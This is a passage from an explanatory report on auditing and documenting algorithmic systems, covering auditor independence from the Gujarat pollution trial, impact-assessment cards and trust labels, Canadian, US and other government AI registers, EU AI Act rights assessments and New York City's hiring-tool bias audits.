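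A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and air pollution hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

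The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they were more than ten times the limit.

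### Several changes at once

Every factory in the new group got all four changes (random assignment, a fixed fee from a pool, re-checks and pay for accuracy), so the trial measured only their combined effect. Testing every combination would mean splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30 each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

Some combinations also make little sense. If a central pool pays but the factory still picks the auditor, audit firms with a reputation for leniency will get more work. If someone else picks the auditor but nobody rechecks the readings, the auditor can skip the measurements and keep the money, or take a side payment from the factory.

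The results give some clues about individual parts of the new system. Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported in the new group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old group and the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. Extra income alone doesn't seem to make auditors more honest, since firms working under both systems received it and still reported more leniently for the factories that paid them directly.

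Audits in the trial were more accurate when a common pool, rather than the audited firm, paid the auditors, as *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, and a reform that changed only the source of the money might achieve much less.

### Whether the result carries over to AI audits

Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it. Some AI audits have something comparable. For example, the impact ratio in the invented county's audit is a simple calculation that a second firm could repeat from the same records. There is no comparably settled way to measure whether a chatbot manipulates people or whether an impact assessment considered the right harms, so two auditors can disagree on these questions without either being dishonest. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors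 who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent, so measures can improve, but they have to improve before re-checks can expose a biased auditor.

Re-checks could cost less for software than for factory emissions. A second team could run the same applications through the same version of the model and should get the same outcomes if the model is deterministic, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. However, the vendor would have to give the second team access to that version, and the county's vendor refused to give even the first auditor that access.

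The trial also depended on a regulator that could act on bad audit results. Before the trial, officials reviewed audit reports mostly as a formality because they didn't believe them. But the regulator also ran its own inspections, and in the year before the trial about 10% of the factories had their utilities cut off at least once as a penalty. Factories therefore had a reason to care when the audits became more truthful. A company that publishes a voluntary audit of its AI system often faces no such regulator, so more honest reports might change very little.

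The biggest difference between the Gujarat and county audits may be how they misled. Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, which re-checks are good at catching. The county's auditor reported correct numbers for a narrow scope, so a re-check would confirm them. For AI audits, an outside body would probably have to set the scope and criteria as well as choose the auditor. The Gujarat trial didn't test this because the audit rules already fixed which pollutants to measure.

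### Having someone else choose and pay

Raji and colleagues want changes like these. They reviewed audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and concluded that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one when the audited organization picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

Their main proposal is an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. The model is the board that Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron's accounting scandal, to oversee auditors of US public companies. Enron had paid the same firm, Arthur Andersen, for auditing and consulting. A board for AI audits would set their scope and standards, discipline auditors who broke the standards, and decide whether to make auditors rotate between clients or bar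 them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

Raji and colleagues also see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. A company can change its auditor between years, as the social media platform X did with its EU audits. The researchers want a registry where the public or vetted users could read summaries of all audit results, so that a company couldn't hide an audit it disliked.

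Evidence from outside Gujarat also supports selecting and paying auditors independently, although it comes from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

The case for relying only on *accreditation*, in which a recognised body vouches for an auditor's competence, is weaker. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every system they reviewed where the audited party selects and pays a third-party auditor, and they recommend it for AI. But Gujarat's old system already had certified auditors and a rotation rule, and its auditors still reported compliance that the re-checks didn't find. A board that accredited auditors but changed nothing else could easily have the same problem.

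One objection is cost, since the new system in Gujarat nearly doubled the audit fee. Using assumptions they call strong, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per factory in total and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. AI audits may cost far more, and their benefits are harder to price. Raji and colleagues note that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules introduced after Enron, and that broad "ethics audits" could be expensive for start-ups.

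Expertise in auditing AI systems is also scarce. In Gujarat, more certified auditors volunteered than the trial could use, but they were measuring familiar pollutants. An auditor might need a long time to understand how a large platform handles the data behind its housing advertisements, and assigning a new auditor every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, which seems a reasonable compromise because the client still couldn't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. The supply of auditors could also grow if accreditation were open to law firms, journalists and public interest groups, as Raji and colleagues propose.

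Companies may object most strongly to letting in auditors they didn't choose. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Raji and colleagues answer that every audit system they reviewed gives auditors some privileged access, and that auditors who leaked secrets could lose their credentials. They also point to the US standards agency NIST, which tests companies' face recognition models through an interface without taking the models.

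The current international standard in this area, ISO/IEC 42006, is more modest. It applies to bodies that audit and certify an organization's management system for AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes it as setting impartiality requirements for these bodies. The client can still pay the certifier, and Gujarat's auditors also worked under formal safeguards, so a lot depends on whether anyone checks the certifiers' work.

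Ghanem and Al-Bander criticize professional codes for treating independence as yes-or-no, and propose a scale from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organization that the audited party pays scores 2, and they say most third-party algorithm audits are of this kind. To score 3, the auditor needs enforceable access rights, and someone other than the audited party must appoint and pay it.

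They add that auditors who use AI can lack independence in another way. If an AI auditor is built on the same model as the system it examines, it may have the same blind spots, and hiring more such auditors helps surprisingly little. For $n$ auditors whose misses have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the equivalent number of independent auditors is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

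With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above two. The 0.5 is an illustration, and the real correlation would depend on the systems.

### Testing a shorter summary on readers

Even an honest report is of limited use to people who can't get through it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short, structured alternative to the usual impact assessment report and tested whether people could use it.

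They began with three focus groups, with 12 participants in total: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public. The participants sketched their own cards and proposed requirements such as plain language, a list of risks with planned responses, and a way to report problems. The final card covers a system's purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, its benefits and risks, the data and models it uses, and whom to contact. A code on the card links to the full report.

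The researchers then recruited 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant used the card for one hypothetical system and a longer report for another, in varying order. One system was a supermarket checkout that recognised customers' faces, and the other read licence plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote a short email supporting or opposing the system.

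Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document a participant had used, scored each email from 1 to 5. An email scored well if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and used varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and planned responses. Participants also rated each document on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The table gives averages, with the report first and the card second.

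| Group | Email quality (1–5) | Time taken (min:sec) | Usability (0–100) | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7:40 → 6:05 | 59 → 67 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9:55 → 7:24 | 58 → 69 | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6:34 → 5:26 | 49 → 63 | 70% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report. That is a large effect for a change of format, though the public's average score was still slightly below the middle of the scale.

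The scoring probably favoured the card somewhat. Raters gave credit for mentioning risks, benefits and planned responses, and the card sets these out side by side, so a participant could score well by copying a few of them into an email. The researchers didn't report a separate test of whether participants understood the system, and the score didn't depend on whether a participant's recommendation was sensible. The researchers also designed the card and wrote the report it was compared with, although they based the report on published examples.

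Some participants preferred the report because it gave them more information. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier test of short and long descriptions of AI models. People found the short descriptions easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

### Labels and trust

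A certification label is far shorter than the card and may tell people only that someone has checked the system. Experiments have had mixed results on whether labels raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites studies with both results, along with the possible explanation that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for systems at either extreme.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust*, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect participants' trust in an AI system, but that trust rose if participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system has a certain property, even though they understood this kind of seal least.

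In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a system more when the evidence behind it is stronger. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an adviser. One group got an automated adviser with no further information. A second group's automated adviser came with a certificate from a reliable agency that its processes were unbiased, and a third group's came with a proof that it took investors' preferences into account. A comparison group got a certified human adviser.

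A proof covers every possible input, so it is much stronger evidence about the property it concerns than a certificate is. Yet the type of assurance had almost no effect on trust. Participants appeared to invest more with the verified adviser, but the researchers present this only as a descriptive difference.

The researchers then told participants whether their investment had succeeded or failed, which changed trust substantially. That result was weak evidence of the adviser's quality, because a single investment can fail through bad luck and the proof did not guarantee a profit. The proof was strong evidence about one part of the adviser's quality, but participants hardly reacted to it.

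OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of the research, reports another experiment, in which 644 participants could judge an AI system's quality for themselves by using it to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those with a certified system trusted it more (an average score of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterward, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and unreliable systems disappointed people more if they were certified. Certification did help people follow the system's correct advice more often, especially when the system was unreliable overall.

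In this experiment, people's trust reflected the system's quality only after they had used it. Someone who applies for benefits in the invented county gets one decision. They can't easily tell whether it was a mistake or compare it with other people's, so they may never correct the first impression they got from a label.

### Clear summaries can still be wrong

The gains from the Impact Assessment Card don't show that a card's contents are true. The supermarket systems didn't exist, so the card couldn't be checked against their actual performance. If a company leaves a serious risk out of a card for a real system, readers will understand the card just as quickly and may write equally good emails based on it.

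Turning the county's one-sentence summary into a card wouldn't tell readers about the excluded applicants or the needless delays unless the county chose to include them. A clearer format might make those omissions easier to spot, for example if the card had a compulsory box for excluded groups. Researchers could test this by giving people cards for a real system, leaving a known failure out of half of them, and counting how many readers ask about it.

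## Published government impact assessments and registers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, and publish the final results, before they start using software that makes or supports *administrative decisions*. These are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments assess their own systems, using a form with compulsory fields.

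The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to Government of Canada guidance (2024). It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and the Canadian Armed Forces, as well as software that departments developed before April 2020 or are still testing.

### How answers become an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about *mitigation*, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169. Of those points, 55 are for questions about data, 52 for questions about the impact on people, and 62 for questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

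The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, but they matter only if the department gets at least 80% of them. With a raw score of $R$ and a mitigation score of $M$:

$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, which determines what the department has to do. The requirements below come from the directive's 2023 text. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed new wording, so some details may differ now.

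| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and online documentation | Notice and online documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
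| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose the invented county filled in the Canadian form for its fraud model and got a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts the model at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the model stays at Level III, and a person has to make every final decision. A 62nd point would lower the score to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. That point could come from one more documented safeguard, even one unrelated to the risks that put the model at Level III.

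The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. If a department doesn't know the answer, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing lowers the raw score. A department that never looked for problems with its data could end up with a lower impact level than one that looked and found some. The Secretariat tells departments to have documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it, which might discourage careless answers but doesn't stop a department that honestly doesn't know from getting a lower risk score.

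Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. They publish the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. The directive does not require them to publish the earlier version, which would show which risks a department recognised at the outset and what it then changed. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system changes significantly.

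Systems at Level II and above also need peer review. For systems below Level IV, this is the only outside check in the table. Level IV systems also need Treasury Board approval. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department selects the reviewers, who can be academics, experts from other government bodies, or a contracted vendor. The department may publish a plain-language summary instead of the whole review. A review by a contracted vendor amounts to a commissioned audit, and the evidence from Gujarat gives some reason to worry about such audits.

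### Reading published assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers software the department uses on work permit applications. The form lists the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A", so these lines don't show who vouches for the answers. The current form improves on this with a field for the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program.

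The project's title, "Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations of In-Canada Work Permit Applications", is more useful. The software sorts applications and can find an applicant eligible, and the word "positive" suggests that it leaves refusals to officers. IRCC says the purpose is to help its decision makers work more efficiently. Applicants whom the software doesn't clear would probably want to know how much longer they will wait and whether officers treat the lack of automatic clearance as a bad sign, but the title and stated purpose don't cover either question.

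The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a 20-page document, including a score page, on a machine-learning system for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs.

| Line | Answer | What a reader learns | What the line leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Content generation", defined to include categorizing and triage | The system may sort cases and not write text | Which of these it does |
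| Impact level | 1 | The department's answers put it in the lowest band | How often the system is wrong |
| Raw score | 30 | About 18% of today's maximum | Whether unknown answers lowered the score |
| Mitigation score | 29 | About 38% of today's maximum | Whether the missing safeguards matter for this system |
| Current score | 30 | The department earned no deduction | Nothing more, since it follows from the two scores above |
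| Peer review | None | No outside expert had to check the answers | Whether one did anyway |
| Notice | None | The department need not tell claimants about the system | Whether it tells them |
| Human involvement | Decisions may go ahead without it | The rules allow full automation | Whether staff review the output in practice |

The percentages are approximate because an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. For the same reason, raw scores from different years aren't comparable.

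Canada's AI register also lists what appears to be the same system, and describes its job as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". If the model wrongly flags a case this way, a claimant might miss out on money. Level I could still be the right rating if such mistakes are rare and easy to reverse. But the rating comes from answers to a questionnaire, and a reader would need test results to know how often the mistakes happen. The low mitigation score had no consequences because the system was already at the lowest level.

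World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of Canada's published assessments were about systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a formal inquiry in December 2023, lists seven published assessments, including one for a Level II system that sorts visa applications from abroad. The Open Government Portal shows that this assessment was released in January 2022 and last modified in January 2025. IRCC released another assessment, on study permit extensions, in November 2025, and the portal shows a modification less than five months later. Departments therefore change these records after publication, but a modification date alone doesn't show whether the change was substantive, such as a new risk score, or minor, such as a corrected typo.

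### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Algorithm registers cover far more systems than impact assessments do, but in much less detail. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organizations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as who built each system, and coded the descriptions for what departments wrote about data, staff and uncertainty. They didn't measure how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the findings from the descriptions.

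About 86% of the systems are for government employees. About 44% were in development and 39% in production. Vendors developed 38% of the systems, including 46 developed by Microsoft. About 21% use personal information, and for 24% the department didn't specify what data the system uses.

Departments wrote a lot about efficiency and very little about how employees use a system's output. Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The agency gave almost no information on how officers review the flags, so travellers can't tell from the register whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically triggers further screening.

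The entries also vary in how openly they acknowledge uncertainty. Departments called some systems pilots or experiments, but described others only in terms of speed and convenience, even where software often gets the task wrong. For a tool that checks identity documents, the department used the phrase "when certain criteria are met" but did not discuss blurred photographs or new kinds of forgery. Few entries said how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes.

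Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. They cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario, which found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The directive covers only tools that make or support administrative decisions, but many of the tools in the federal register search documents, translate or summarize, so the 4% figure isn't a compliance rate. Nobody can work out how many departments are breaking the rule without knowing how many of the 303 tools it applies to.

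Some systems may be missing. Canada has over 200 departments and agencies, and those without entries may have no AI or may not have reported it. IRCC processes visa, study permit and work permit applications with software called Chinook, which critics have raised concerns about for years. No entry is called Chinook. IRCC may have listed it under another name, or the government may not count it as AI, and Das and colleagues couldn't determine which. They studied only the entries, so they can't tell whether a department whose entry has little detail also has weak safeguards.

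### How US agencies changed their entries

Canada's second register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first. US federal agencies have already published three inventories of their AI uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares them. A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over.

| Inventory | Entries | Fields per entry |
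|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

Following a single system through the three releases was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, the other two used different formats, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers matched identical titles automatically, scored the remaining pairs for similarity and checked the likely matches by hand. They linked 1,332 uses in the 2024 data to entries in the 2025 data. They compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years, so that a change in the rules wouldn't look like a change in an agency's openness.

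The inventories improved in some ways. Agencies that had to say whether a system was built in-house or by a contractor left the answer blank about a fifth of the time in 2024, and under 3% of the time in 2025. Blank answers about demographic data, such as age or sex, fell from 58% to 35%. Yet fewer entries named the demographic variables (36, down from 65), because many agencies filled the box with general assurances.

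The White House budget office (OMB), which runs the inventory, dropped some questions, including whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. It also moved common commercial products to a separate file, where each agency reports only whether it uses them for listed tasks. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but none had to describe the data or oversight involved in any particular use.

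Agencies could also remove a system from the category with the most questions. In 2025, they had to answer questions on training, monitoring and appeals only for deployed "high-impact" uses. Of 272 uses linked across both years that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of these to a category that requires a written justification and the other 28 to "not high-impact", which requires none. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28.

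The written justifications were often not about the system. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a restatement of the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in that category. The sentence could be true of every entry, but outsiders cannot check it. Inconsistent classifications give more cause for doubt. PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

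Finally, agencies overwrote their earlier answers. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, it left the questions about data blank. Department of Homeland Security officials use a tool called Hurricane Score in managing people's cases, and the department conceded that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements for an individual. In 2024, the department reported an established process for people to contest the outcome, but in 2025 it answered that the law precluded an appeal. It did not explain the change, which is not apparent from the 2025 entry alone.

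Among linked uses that had to describe their data in both years, 140 gained a description and 46 lost one, so these losses do not show a general retreat by the government. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the gains and Veterans Affairs for 34 of the losses, which means the pattern mostly reflects how two departments filled in their forms. Veterans Affairs also accounted for 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact uses across the government that left the question on potential impacts blank. These counts come from the files as they stood in April 2026. Veterans Affairs later completed its risk answers for most of its uses and moved the others into categories that no longer required them.

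An answer can therefore disappear because OMB dropped the question, the agency reclassified the system, a form is late, or the system itself changed. The latest file doesn't show which of these happened. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a log of changes, a reason for every reclassification, and separate labels for answers that are late, withheld or no longer required. These measures would cost little compared with an audit, and most would reveal nothing about how a system works.

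### What other registers ask for

Most governments publish less than the US does. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. According to one of the report's two forewords, fewer than one in five "require disclosure" of government AI systems; according to the other, fewer than one in five "disclose" their own use. These claims differ because a government may disclose without a law that requires it, but the practice is uncommon on either reading.

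*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the registers' blank forms as well as their entries. It uses 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorts the forms' questions into 23 types. Every register had questions about the system's name and the organization responsible. Only the Dutch and US registers had questions about risks, only the French and US registers about external evaluation, and only the French and Dutch registers about the legal basis. Only the US register had a question about how people can appeal.

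Registers with more questions usually have more unanswered ones. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 types of information, but agencies had answered only 55% of the questions on average. Argentina's register covered five types and was complete. Ranking registers by completion would put Argentina far ahead, although a half-filled US entry typically contains more information. Das and Guha sensibly distinguish between questions a register omits and questions an agency leaves unanswered, because the government has to fix the omissions and the agency has to supply the missing answers.

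For the Netherlands, the national register had 1,507 records and a European database had 168, but researchers could confirm only nine systems that appeared in both. Differences in names and language will have hidden some matches. Even so, a person who searches one register and finds nothing can't conclude that the government has no such system.

Germany has no federal register like the Dutch one. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines the two closest substitutes. One is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, a "marketplace of AI opportunities" for the federal administration, with 115 active systems in May 2026. The other is Plattform Lernende Systeme, a showcase of 1,305 AI projects from research and industry. The researchers turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible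 to check from outside.

Both platforms covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose, reasonably well. The marketplace also has boxes for data protection impact assessments, which the research platform lacks, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. Neither platform has a clearly identifiable way to comment on an individual entry, and the researchers couldn't tell whether either keeps old versions of its entries. The researchers found no systems from the federal police on either platform, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

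The checklist is a somewhat unfair test because neither platform was set up to hold the government to account. The marketplace mainly helps officials find software they can reuse, and participation is voluntary. The result is more useful as a warning that making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that anyone fills it in. An empty field shows readers that information is missing, but they can't tell whether the agency never did the assessment or did one and kept it private.

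Published assessments are scarce even in the Netherlands, which has one of the larger registers. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that 5% of entries in the Dutch register included a fundamental rights assessment and that over half of municipalities had registered nothing.

### Fundamental rights assessments under the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system that the Act classes as high-risk. It applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic, is exempt. These rules are from the version adopted in 2024, and the EU amended the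 Act in 2026.

Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to a national regulator, using a standard template. This is better than a voluntary assessment because someone with legal powers receives it. But the regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment before the deployer goes ahead, so the process is closer to a notification than to the Wyoming drilling permit.

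The full assessment doesn't have to be public. Article 71 creates a public EU database of high-risk systems, and public authorities that register their use of a system there must include a summary of the assessment's findings. Private companies don't have to register as deployers. A bank would therefore assess its credit-scoring model, report to the regulator and owe its customers no summary. (The largest online platforms write their own risk assessments under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

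The public also gets no summary for some of the most sensitive uses. Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section of the database, and the 2024 text doesn't require the summary in that section either. Secrecy has a justification in some of these cases, since a smuggler could learn from a description of how border officers select vehicles. It is less obvious why an asylum applicant shouldn't know that an authority had considered the risk of a mistranslated interview.

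Another gap comes from the definition of AI. Peljto and colleagues point to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, which give linear and logistic regression, both standard statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. A vendor could build a fraud score like the invented county's with logistic regression. The Commission also cautions that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list of which systems count as AI. Families would wait the same five weeks for their money whichever method produced the score, so a definition based on technique is a poor guide to which systems need an assessment.

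When Peljto and colleagues checked in February 2026, the EU database was not yet open to the public, so they had no summaries to examine. The German marketplace is weak evidence of what those summaries will look like. It already has fields that match parts of Article 27, such as the people affected and the oversight measures, but agencies had filled them in inconsistently. They might take more care once the law requires this information.

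### Why self-written assessments may miss harms

In all these systems, the organization that wants to use the software decides what to write about it. In a 2021 article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that an assessment depends on information that only the people building a system have, so any law requiring one has to leave them some discretion and rely on their cooperation. Companies will use this discretion under commercial pressure, so they may avoid writing down a risk that could later appear in a lawsuit, or treat the assessment as a compliance exercise to finish quickly. Selbst still favoured requiring assessments, partly because even imperfect ones create documents that lawmakers can use to learn how companies make these decisions.

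Selbst was writing mostly about private companies, but the US inventories show something similar in government. The Justice Department met the formal requirement for a justification with almost no effort by repeating the same sentence. Agencies have an incentive to take systems out of the high-impact category, because each one removed saves them a page of questions. That doesn't prove bad faith, since some systems presumably never belonged in the category.

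In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, also from 2021, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that even an organization trying to be honest will tend to choose measures of impact that make sense internally but may be far from the harms people experience. The Canadian form is open to this criticism. It adds points for harms such as a long delay or a wrongful refusal to points for the project and the data, so a reader who sees a raw score of 30 can't tell which kind of harm the department had in mind. Metcalf and colleagues also wanted affected people to help define the impacts. Canada's form has a question about whom departments consulted, but consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can consult nobody and still qualify for the 15% deduction.

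Homeland Security's reason for leaving one tool out of the high-impact category shows the same gap. It wrote that officials could use the results only for "investigative leads" and not to decide on enforcement. The department treats a lead as having little impact because it isn't a decision, but someone investigated because of a false match would probably consider the impact substantial.

The best evidence in favour of self-written records concerns their effects inside the organization. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made Dutch civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The oversight bodies and campaigners she studied found the published information of limited use, so the public may benefit mostly from the decisions officials make while preparing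 an entry. Those benefits are hard for outsiders to verify, because a department that drops a bad idea while drafting an entry has nothing to publish.

Weak entries can also help outsiders investigate a system. Researchers could spot the reversal on Hurricane Score appeals only because Homeland Security had published both answers. In July 2026 the department updated its inventory to list the tool as retired. There is no evidence that publication or criticism led to that decision, and the department may simply have replaced the tool. But without the inventory, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding out that the tool existed or that the department had stopped using it.

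## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The US and Canadian inventories consist mostly of agencies' descriptions of their own systems. New York City requires employers to publish an outside auditor's statistics on whom their hiring software selects, which are easier to check. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the audits that employers have posted are some of the best evidence of what such a law produces.

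### Which tools and employers the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a candidate, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A 2023 rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed this phrase to cases where the output is the only factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other evidence.

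The law covers jobs based at least part time in a city office, and remote jobs attached to one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, explains that the law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only to people who have applied for a specific position. An employer doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés with AI and decide whom to invite to apply, and the people the software never suggests won't appear in any audit's statistics.

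The employer decides whether its tool is covered. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading further, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score a weight of 30%, a skills test 30% and an interview 40%, so it doesn't. If the second company's recruiters in practice stop reading when they see a low score, the tool is probably covered, but an outsider would have no way of knowing. Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is out of scope.

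### What the auditor calculates and what the employer posts

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks and pays the auditor, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't keep a list of approved auditors.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, as in the county's audit. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

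Many tools give every candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who scored above the median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates, which can differ greatly from the rates at which the employer selects applicants. If 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women in a sample score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The law doesn't require the auditor to calculate the ratio of selection rates for these tools.

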